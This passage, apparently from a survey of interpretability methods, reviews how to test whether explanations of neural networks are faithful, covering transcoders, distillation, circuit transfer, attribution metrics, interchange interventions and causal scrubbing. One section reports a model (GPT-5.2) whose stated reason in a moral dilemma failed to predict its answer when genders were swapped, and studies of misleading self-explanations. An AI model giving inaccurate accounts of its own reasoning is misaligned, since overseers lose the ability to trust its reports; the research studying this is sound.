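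Jacobian matching also needs the slopes of the network's layer, so it loses the main convenience of comparing outputs. It checks those slopes only at the training inputs.

Real transcoders match a model's slopes poorly. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of an 18-layer language model in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, and found that the similarity appeared to fall as the transcoders got larger. They also describe transcoder features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that language models add by transforming a geometric representation of numbers. If so, the table gives the right sums but by a different method from the model's. Lindsey and colleagues' alternative uses sparsely active matrices instead of features, and its Jacobians were substantially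 closer to the model's.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and of a layer in Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure alone is weak evidence that the transcoder is unfaithful, because any explanation with few active features can match only part of a dense layer's Jacobian. In the model's later layers, keeping only the most active of the layer's own neurons did about as well as the transcoder or better. A more worrying result is that nearly all of the similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons. The remaining features reached a similarity of only about 0.05.

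Those remaining features also varied between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. When each transcoder had 256,000 features, about 20,400 features in one had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of these copied single neurons. Agreement with the same layer on the same data therefore left most of the features undetermined.

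Agreement with a layer's output can also be a poor predictor of agreement with the model's final output. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for their combined output. The resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original than the transcoders had, but a much larger error in reproducing the layer's output. Some of what transcoders learn to reduce that error apparently has no effect on the model's predictions.

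### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced this design because it makes circuits much simpler. A feature that persists through ten layers appears once instead of ten times.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the ordinary neurons in their 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. To study a single prompt, they add the remaining errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns, which makes the outputs identical by construction. They warn that this agreement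 does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives an example with a known answer. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

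e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false. In this explanation, the final answer is computed directly from the inputs, but in the network it depends on e, f, g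 and h.

An ordinary transcoder for each layer also reproduced everything perfectly, and the second-layer features correctly read only the four intermediate values. More data could not have distinguished the two explanations, because the task is defined only for the 16 inputs.

The researchers attribute the shortcut to how the penalty treats features that write to several layers. The penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features writing to one layer each would have a total length of 2. Once a feature is active, writing to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than using a second feature would, so training favors features that start in early layers and write to layers far ahead.

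They then looked for signs of this in real models. On GPT-2 small, they trained both kinds of transcoder with about 12 to 15 active features per layer on average. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the cross-layer version's contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers, while the per-layer version's contributions built up steadily with depth.

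The two versions can also support different accounts of the same behavior. Gemma 2 2B correctly continues the MIT software license with "sell" after a list of verbs. The per-layer circuit combined features for words related to selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer circuit suggested that the model had memorized the license. The verb-list features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 control prompts, so they were not specific to the license.

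This favors the per-layer account but is not conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma and that the intermediate steps might be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. Lookup tables may also be less practical in real models, which have far more than 16 possible inputs. The researchers proposed penalizing what a feature writes to each layer separately, but had not tested this. Shabalin and Piotrowski add some preliminary support, finding that in two language models, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93.

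### Imitation in knowledge distillation

Imperfect agreement was an issue in knowledge distillation, which dates from 2006, long before it was one for transcoders. Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs, usually so that a smaller model can replace the teacher. Most researchers judged students by their accuracy, but *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) examined how often students gave the same answer as the teacher.

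When small networks classified handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. But on photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher and so could have matched it perfectly. When the teacher was a group of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best training recipe.

Part of this agreement did not come from imitation. A network that is right 75% of the time must agree with one that is right 95% of the time on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. To measure this, Stanton and colleagues trained other students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own students did. An agreement score for an explanation needs a similar baseline, such as the agreement between the network and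 an explanation of another network trained for the same task.

The main obstacle was training, since students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they were learning from. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on those images only from 79% to 83%. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's own. The students still failed when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but reached nearly 100% agreement at 37.5%. A student could therefore match its teacher almost perfectly, but training achieved this only when it started near the teacher's weights.

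*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared 30 pairs of teachers and students that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from the teacher in every pair, by more than half on average. The distilled students also repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than identical students trained without a teacher. Shared mistakes are better evidence of imitation than shared right answers, because two good networks can reach the right answers independently.

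Other studies looked inside the student. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) found that students can reorganize, compress or discard the teacher's components, and often rely more heavily on fewer components. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) followed two known circuits from the 12-layer GPT-2 to its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2.

One circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to" with the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases and the student in 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The other circuit completes a range of years with a later year. On this task, the student scored 87.3% and GPT-2 scored 94.0%. One of the student's attention heads closely reproduced the attention pattern of a GPT-2 head that compares years, but the student's head was in a much earlier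 layer.

DistilGPT-2 predicted text noticeably worse overall, so it is not an example of close agreement hiding a different mechanism. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 52% higher on simple stories. But that average did not show that one ability had survived and the other had collapsed. To address the limits of imitation, *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trained students to match the teacher's circuits as well as its outputs. These students outperformed ones trained on outputs alone.

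### The case for comparing outputs

Despite these problems, comparing outputs has practical advantages over the other tests. For each input, it takes one run of the network and one of the explanation, whereas removing each subcomponent of the VPD decomposition in turn would take about 10,000 runs. An outside auditor can also compare outputs without seeing the network's weights or activations. But if the developer provides only text, the auditor can't compute the KL divergence and has to compare answers.

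A model that agrees more closely with a network's outputs sometimes also matches its internals more closely. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that image classifiers trained on a teacher's outputs developed internal features more like the teacher's than classifiers trained on the correct labels did, especially with little data. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a language model built so that the true components of each layer's output are known. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's output without modeling how the layer computes it, had 3.8 times the error of a transcoder. The transcoder's components were also much closer to the true ones.

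The test is most useful when an explanation fails it. Two systems that carry out the same computation must give the same output, so any disagreement larger than a rounding error proves that the explanation is wrong or incomplete for that input. Anyone can check such a counterexample, and it shows where to look for what is missing. However, the explanation may still be right about the parts it does describe. A circuit can describe a real mechanism correctly and still give wrong outputs because it leaves out a second one. A replacement model that matches half of the top tokens could be right about some features and wrong about others, and its overall score does not show which.

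## Agreement on unfamiliar and altered inputs

An explanation built from one kind of input may match the network only on that kind. A tester can check for this by trying a new kind of input, altering an input in a known way, or searching for inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree. Any of these would expose the pruned |x| network, which is wrong for every negative number. With larger networks, the results depend much more on which new inputs, alterations or search method the tester chooses.

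### New kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The attention head in the second layer finds that bracket by comparing queries with keys.

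In one of several simplifications of this head, Friedman and colleagues kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most over 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have concluded that the original had not learned the general rule.

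In another simplified network, the head attended only to its highest-scoring position. This network matched the original closely except on strings with deeper nesting than any in training. The original was right about 75% of the time on those strings, and the simplified network did slightly better. This simplification uses no data, so the mismatch cannot come from an unlucky sample of training strings.

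The researchers found similar gaps when they took networks trained to complete Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that follow a precise rule, such as closing a bracket, than for those where the nearby text contains several clues.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran comparable tests on circuits in language models in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs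 of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

Some of these failures are large. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But the criterion counts small shortfalls too, so circuits are useless on other prompts less often than the totals suggest. A circuit that fails to transfer may still be right about the prompts it came from, though the failure counts against the broader claim that it is the model's circuit for the whole task.

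A circuit that passes on more kinds of input may simply contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on an even mixture of addition problems and box questions, and compared it with circuits for each task alone:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
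| Mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. But 15% of its connections appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, so it looks like two circuits side by side, which its scores alone would not have shown.

Two studies of the same grammatical skill, matching an English verb to its subject in number ("The keys to the cabinet are"), reached nearly opposite conclusions. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the task can take countless forms. They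 also tried networks trained to be sparse and found no strong evidence that sparsity solves the problem.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit in Pythia-1b with only 18 neurons and one attention head. They found it on sentences like the one about the keys, where a phrase separates the subject from the verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb form there. It removed 86% and 76% for two kinds of relative clause, 67% when nothing came between subject and verb, and 73% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. However, the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

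The two studies may conflict partly because Wu and colleagues compared lists of connections, while Yao and colleagues tested whether one circuit still worked on new sentences. The overlap between two circuits can be a poor predictor of whether they transfer. Rai and colleagues divided the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either, and got a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. But an overlap of almost zero is harder to dismiss. The first two studies also used different models, and Yao and colleagues selected some of their neurons by hand.

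A circuit may also change between easy and hard versions of a task because the network has not learned one general method and processes them differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found that the consistency of a model's circuit across subtasks predicted how well the model generalized to longer inputs, new structures and new combinations.

### Models with similar test scores but different rules

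Even networks trained almost identically can agree on familiar data but diverge on unfamiliar data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer.

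The models fell into two groups with average accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9% on ordinary test data. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it. The larger group got 30.1% of these right and the smaller group 9.6%. Both groups often treated shared words as evidence that the second sentence followed from the first, but the smaller group behaved almost as if word order did not matter.

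Juneja and colleagues found the groups without using these trick sentences. For two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, they computed the loss L of the mixtures αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1. The barrier between the models is

largest value over α of L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B)]

Juneja and colleagues used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. If both models had a loss of 0.4 and the model halfway between them had 0.6, this barrier would be at least 0.2. Barriers tended to be low within a group and high between groups, even when the team measured loss only on training data. A tester with no unfamiliar data could therefore have noticed that the models split into groups, but could not have told what the split meant.

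Plain weight distance also separated the groups well. Juneja and colleagues raise the possibility that distance, more than the barriers, determines how a model generalizes. Distance was more informative here than in many earlier examples because these models all started from the same pretrained weights. When the researchers tried to align neurons across models, the best match they found left every neuron in its place, so reordering probably added little to the distances. The distances were also informative because the researchers had many similar models to compare, which someone testing a single explanation does not have.

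The pattern does not always hold. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, did not form clear groups. On a grammar task, only one of 48 BERT models stood apart from the others, and it generalized best. The method also requires networks with the same architecture because it averages their weights, so it cannot compare a network with a transcoder.

### Three scores for an altered input

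A new kind of input usually differs from the old kind in many ways at once. Altering a single input shows more precisely what the output depends on. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures that use this idea to test feature rankings. Let s(x) be the score that the network gives to the answer someone wants to explain:

infidelity = average over changes I of ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the chosen features kept)

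comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the chosen features removed)

Infidelity works as in the |x| example, except that φ now lists the importance of several features and φ · I adds up their predicted effects. Lower values are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher values are better for comprehensiveness. Low sufficiency means the chosen features alone keep the model's score high, and high comprehensiveness means the score depends on those features.

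Shanklin and colleagues construct an example with four features, which could be items A, B, C and D on a loan form. The full form scores 20. Removing only A lowers the score to 8, removing only B to 17, only C to 18 and only D to 19. When only two items are left, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D.

Suppose three explanations assign different importances to the items, and the tester takes the two most important items in each as the chosen features. The tester measures infidelity by removing one item at a time.

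| Importance of A, B, C, D | Chosen features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Keeping only B and C leaves a score of 7, so their sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Keeping only C and D leaves a score of 6, so their sufficiency is 14. Lower sufficiency is better, so B and C are the better choice by this measure. Removing B and C leaves A and D with a score of 5, for a comprehensiveness of 15. Removing C and D leaves A and B with a score of 1, for a comprehensiveness of 19. Higher comprehensiveness is better, so C and D are the better choice by comprehensiveness.

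The explanation in the first row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one item, but it ranks last on the other two measures because the items interact. Removing A lowers the score by 12 points when the other three items are present, yet A and B by themselves are worth only 1 point. Each measure is accurate for the claim it tests, and which claim matters depends on what the explanation is for.

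### When the altered input is unnatural

Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network trained only on complete loan forms may give a strange score to a form with two items, and a drop in the score might then have little to do with how important the missing items were.

Edits that look more natural can have the same problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied an earlier editing method to descriptions of breast cancer patients and got medically inconsistent cases. Changing only a patient's age, for example, could produce an 80-year-old who has not yet gone through menopause. To avoid this, the researchers used pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. They also warn that changing only one feature at a time can miss interactions like those in the loan example. However, real records cannot test combinations absent from the data.

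Unnatural changes can still be informative if the tester compares them with equally unnatural ones. Oh and Jin describe networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Swapping the marker that labels the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the oddness of a pasted patch cannot explain the whole effect. At new hospitals, where markers and other such features no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance.

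### Predicting altered answers from stated reasons

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by checking whether they help a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the reader predict each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it, so any improvement comes from the explanation. The reader is usually another language model, though *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses people. A reader who knows the subject might give the correct answer instead of the model's, so Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, remind the reader that the model makes mistakes.

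*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. It measures the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Explanations from every model raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible gain.

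The same study found that 5% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The average gain does not reveal such cases, which could matter most to someone checking a model for bias. However, the study found little sign of systematic concealment. Misleading explanations of income predictions, for instance, were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did.

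*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30 responses. Attributing the error to the names predicts this change, but attributing it to weak arithmetic does not.

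Karvonen and colleagues asked a strong language model to predict whether such edits would change a behavior. They gave it either the conversation alone or the conversation plus one of three tools that describe a model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely a link between them. One tool's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

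They also trained models to explain their own behavior, using explanations backed by experiments like the one with the function. The resulting explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific predictions that were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues point to a similar limit in the work of Hase and Potts, whose method gained 35 points on questions where the researchers had planted a hint but only 2 points on more general questions.

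The positive and negative results can both be right. A question about heart disease lists a few features, so an explanation that names the decisive one is useful. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviors because they were surprising, and their strong reader could already infer a lot from the conversation. They also tested activation tools and specially trained explanations, while the positive study tested the explanations that models normally give.

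The studies also disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanations helped readers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits and found that each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. This is evidence against self-knowledge in that task, but it does not rule it out in larger models that explain themselves freely. A helpful explanation also does not have to come from self-knowledge, because it could correctly describe a pattern in the model's answers without describing the computation behind them.

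### Searching for disagreement

A tester can search for the input x that maximizes the disagreement d(f(x), g(x)) between the network and the explanation, instead of choosing new inputs in advance.

Many searches follow the slope of the disagreement, and this can fail even for the pruned |x| network. At x = 2, the network and the explanation both output 2, and they still agree after any small change to x, so the slope is zero and the search doesn't move. A search that starts at −1, where the disagreement is 1, moves toward more negative numbers, and the disagreement grows. Trying random numbers between −100 and 100 would find an error about half the time.

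Random tries do much worse on the function g from the discussion of weight distance. Its output stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope is 10,000 in a narrow band. If both inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1, only about one try in eight million lands in that band. A search for differences in output would never find one above 0.01.

A tester can use a rival explanation to choose which inputs to try. Oh and Jin imagine two models that diagnose X-rays, one from signs of disease and the other from how the patient is positioned. If sick and healthy patients are always positioned differently, the models agree on every X-ray that anyone can collect. They would disagree on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but someone has to create that case, perhaps by editing an image. This is easier when the aim is to explain a network, because a network will run on any image, real or not,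 but the tester still has to suspect that positioning matters.

Language models can propose and test rival explanations. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, an AI agent ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior, for roughly $1 to $2. Each experiment edited the prompt and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

A search that finds no disagreement between the explanation and the network shows only that this method found none with the starting points and computation used. It does not bound the percentage of inputs on which they disagree, as a random sample would, because the search did not draw its inputs at random. Training may also give a network behavior that no feasible search over inputs would find.

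### Agreement on every possible input

Even if a tester checked every input and found no disagreement, the explanation might not share the network's internal structure. Oh and Jin make a similar point about scientific models, that good predictions do not require shared structure. They imagine two models that predict a phenomenon perfectly, only one of which has the phenomenon's internal structure. Any score based on predictions is the same for both, so it cannot show which model has that structure.

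Networks A and B from the discussion of symmetries work differently from the first step on, but they give the same output for every input, so altering an input affects both equally. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are therefore the same for both networks for any given feature ranking, and no search can find an input on which they disagree.

The cross-layer transcoder that replaced a two-step logical circuit with a lookup table also matched its target on every possible input.

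Matching behavior does constrain structure, however, and Oh and Jin go too far in concluding that it doesn't. It rules out every mechanism that would give a different output on even one input. For instance, an explanation that ignores x₂ cannot be right about a network whose output changes with x₂. If a ReLU network's weights are identifiable, complete agreement with a network of the same architecture establishes the mechanism.

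Oh and Jin anticipate part of this objection. They reply that a restriction on a model's structure is an outside assumption, and that it leaves open whatever it does not specify. This is a good reply for a phenomenon whose workings nobody can inspect, but it is weaker for a neural network, because the tester knows the architecture and does not have to assume it. Knowing the architecture helps only if the explanation shares it and the weights are identifiable. Transcoders do not share the architecture of the network they explain, and the weights of networks A and B are not identifiable.

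A model's mechanism can change during training while its behavior stays roughly the same. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b learned to match verbs to subjects within the first 2% of training. Its accuracy was 99.0% at that point and 94.8% at the end. Early on, two attention heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By the end, a head in layer 13 carried most of it. In ten training runs of a smaller model, the three most important heads early in training were never the same three as at the end.

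The outputs were not identical at the two points, so this is weaker evidence than networks A and B provide. The explanation's level of detail also matters. "The model detects whether the subject is plural and passes this on to the verb" may be correct at both points, but a list of the heads involved would be accurate at only one.

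## Intervening on internal states

When two mechanisms give the same output for every input, a tester can still tell them apart by changing the network's internal state partway through a run. The most common method, an interchange intervention, copies part of the internal state from a run on one input into a run on another.

### Swapping one internal state

Take the matching task from the start, where the right answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. To keep it small, let the four items x₁ to x₄ be 0 or 1. The following network, adapted from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, solves this task. Its first layer has four neurons:

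a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), c = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), d = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum a + b is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and c + d does the same for the second pair. The later layers compute

y = ReLU( |(a + b) − (c + d)| − 0.99 × (a + b + c + d) )

This is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so the network's answer is "true" when y = 0.

Suppose someone proposes that the network first works out M, which is whether x₁ equals x₂, and then checks whether x₃ and x₄ have the same relation. M is the only intermediate variable, and the proposal places it in neurons a and b. The test has four steps:

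1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 1, 0, 1). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". Neurons a and b are both 0.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". Now a is 1 and b is 0.
3. Run the base input again, but set a and b to their values from the source. Both sums are now 1, so y = 0 and the answer is "true".
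4. Make the same change in the algorithm. On the base input, set M to "different". The second pair also differs, so the algorithm predicts "true", as the network did.

This agreement is informative because neither input produces "true" by itself. It also counts against a rival algorithm, which compares x₁ with x₃ first and then checks whether x₂ and x₄ have the same relation. Both algorithms return "true" exactly when the number of ones is even, so their outputs match on every input. But after the swap the rival would return "false", because x₁ and x₃ differ in the source while x₂ and x₄ match in the base.

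Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. With h for the neurons that supposedly hold M, it is the share of pairs of base and source inputs for which

network(base, with h from the source) = algorithm(base, with M from the source)

There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs in this example.

| Intermediate variable | Neurons supposed to hold it | IIA |
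|---|---|---|
| Whether x₁ = x₂ | a and b | 100% |
| Whether x₁ = x₂ | a only | 69% |
| Whether x₁ = x₃ | a and b | 50% |

The explanation in the second row has the right algorithm but the wrong location. Neuron a is 1 only when x₁ is larger than x₂, so copying it misses every source in which x₂ is larger. The rival algorithm does no better than guessing, and no other choice of neurons in this layer would help, because the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave all four neurons at 0, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first.

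### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

IIA is a graded version of a stricter relation. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a matching translation ω of interventions, such that

τ(network's state under i) = algorithm's state under ω(i)

for every intervention i that the tester allows. IIA compares only the final answers and averages over the interventions. Geiger and colleagues checked the full relation on a handmade network for the matching task with three shapes, using an algorithm with one intermediate variable per pair. There are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 swaps for each variable and 531,441 that replace both variables from separate sources. The network passed all of them. In larger networks, testers have to settle for a sample.

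Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose two neurons carry p = u + v and q = u − v, where u and v are the variables of an algorithm. If the base input has u = 3 and v = 1, then p = 4 and q = 2. If the source input has u = 5 and v = 2, then p = 7 and q = 3. Copying only p from the source to the base gives p = 7 and q = 2, which corresponds to u = 4.5 and v = 2.5, so the swap changes both variables.

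An alignment map solves this problem. It is an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The tester applies φ, swaps the coordinates that belong to one variable, and applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations. In the example, φ computes u = (p + q)/2 and v = (p − q)/2. Swapping u gives u = 5 and v = 1, which the inverse turns into p = 6 and q = 4.

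Researchers usually find φ by training it. In distributed alignment search, they choose how many coordinates each variable gets, then adjust φ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. They measure IIA on input pairs held out of this training. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount an earlier study of a network trained on the matching task, in which researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in any set of neurons but found them after rotating a layer's activations.

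### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions make changes that should alter the network's answer in a predictable way. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a method that makes only changes that should have no effect. A hypothesis about a network implies that many of its activations are interchangeable, and the method swaps all of them at once.

Causal scrubbing starts from a random input and works backwards from the output. If the hypothesis links an activation to a feature, the method replaces the activation with its value on another random input with the same feature value. It replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with their values on any random input. It then repeats this for whatever feeds into these activations, back to the inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

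One hypothesis is that a and b matter only through whether x₁ = x₂. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), a is 1 and b is 0. Since x₁ and x₂ also differ in the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the method may replace a and b with their values on that input, 0 and 1. The sum a + b is still 1 and the answer stays "true". A second, false hypothesis is that a and b matter only through x₁. The method may then use values from any input with x₁ = 1, including (1, 1, 0, 0), where a and b are both 0. The answer changes to "false", which counts against the hypothesis.

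When researchers call a component irrelevant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. The network may still depend on the component's activations having their usual range. Redwood Research therefore prefers to replace them with activations from a random input, rather than with zeros or averages, because this removes the information and keeps the range.

The score is the share of loss recovered, relative to a baseline with the correct labels shuffled. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The first was about which attention heads inform the answer, the second about how two of these heads work, and the third about how the remaining head works. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of the loss, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit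 more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

As with VPD, the weak baseline inflates these percentages. If the baseline's loss were 0.5, for example, recovering 88% would leave a loss of about 0.06, 200 times the transformer's loss of 0.0003.

The method also showed that one account of induction heads was too simple. These attention heads help a model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". In the simple account, the head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and copies whatever came next. This account recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers expanded the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens and to include several other paths for information. A hypothesis that leaves out a path the network depends on will therefore often score low.

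A high score is weaker evidence, for several reasons that Redwood Research lists:

- If two features always occur together in the data, the method permits the same swaps for both, so it can't detect that a hypothesis names the wrong one.
- It can use only inputs that exist in the dataset. If no other input has the required feature, it has nothing to swap in.
- A network may contain one part that follows a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule where it does not apply. Where the rule does apply, the second part only does harm. A hypothesis that ignores it can get credit for the improvement when the method scrambles it, and this can hide other omissions.
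- Scrambling can reduce noise. Two identical noise terms, each with a variance of 1, add up to a variance of 4. If the method draws them from separate inputs, the variance of the sum is only 2, and the network may perform better for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

Broad hypotheses also score well because they rule out little. For example, a hypothesis that treats the whole network as one step that computes the answer permits no swaps that would damage the network's performance. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis is.

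Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative. Shlegeris thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size, and that other researchers had little incentive to adopt a test that made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that several people had used the method on toy models with decent results.

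### Matching any algorithm to any network

With causal scrubbing, the hypothesis determines which swaps to make. With a trained alignment map, the tester also searches for the swaps that work best, and a powerful enough search can succeed for the wrong reasons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a theorem about what happens when φ can be any invertible function. It has five assumptions:

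- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
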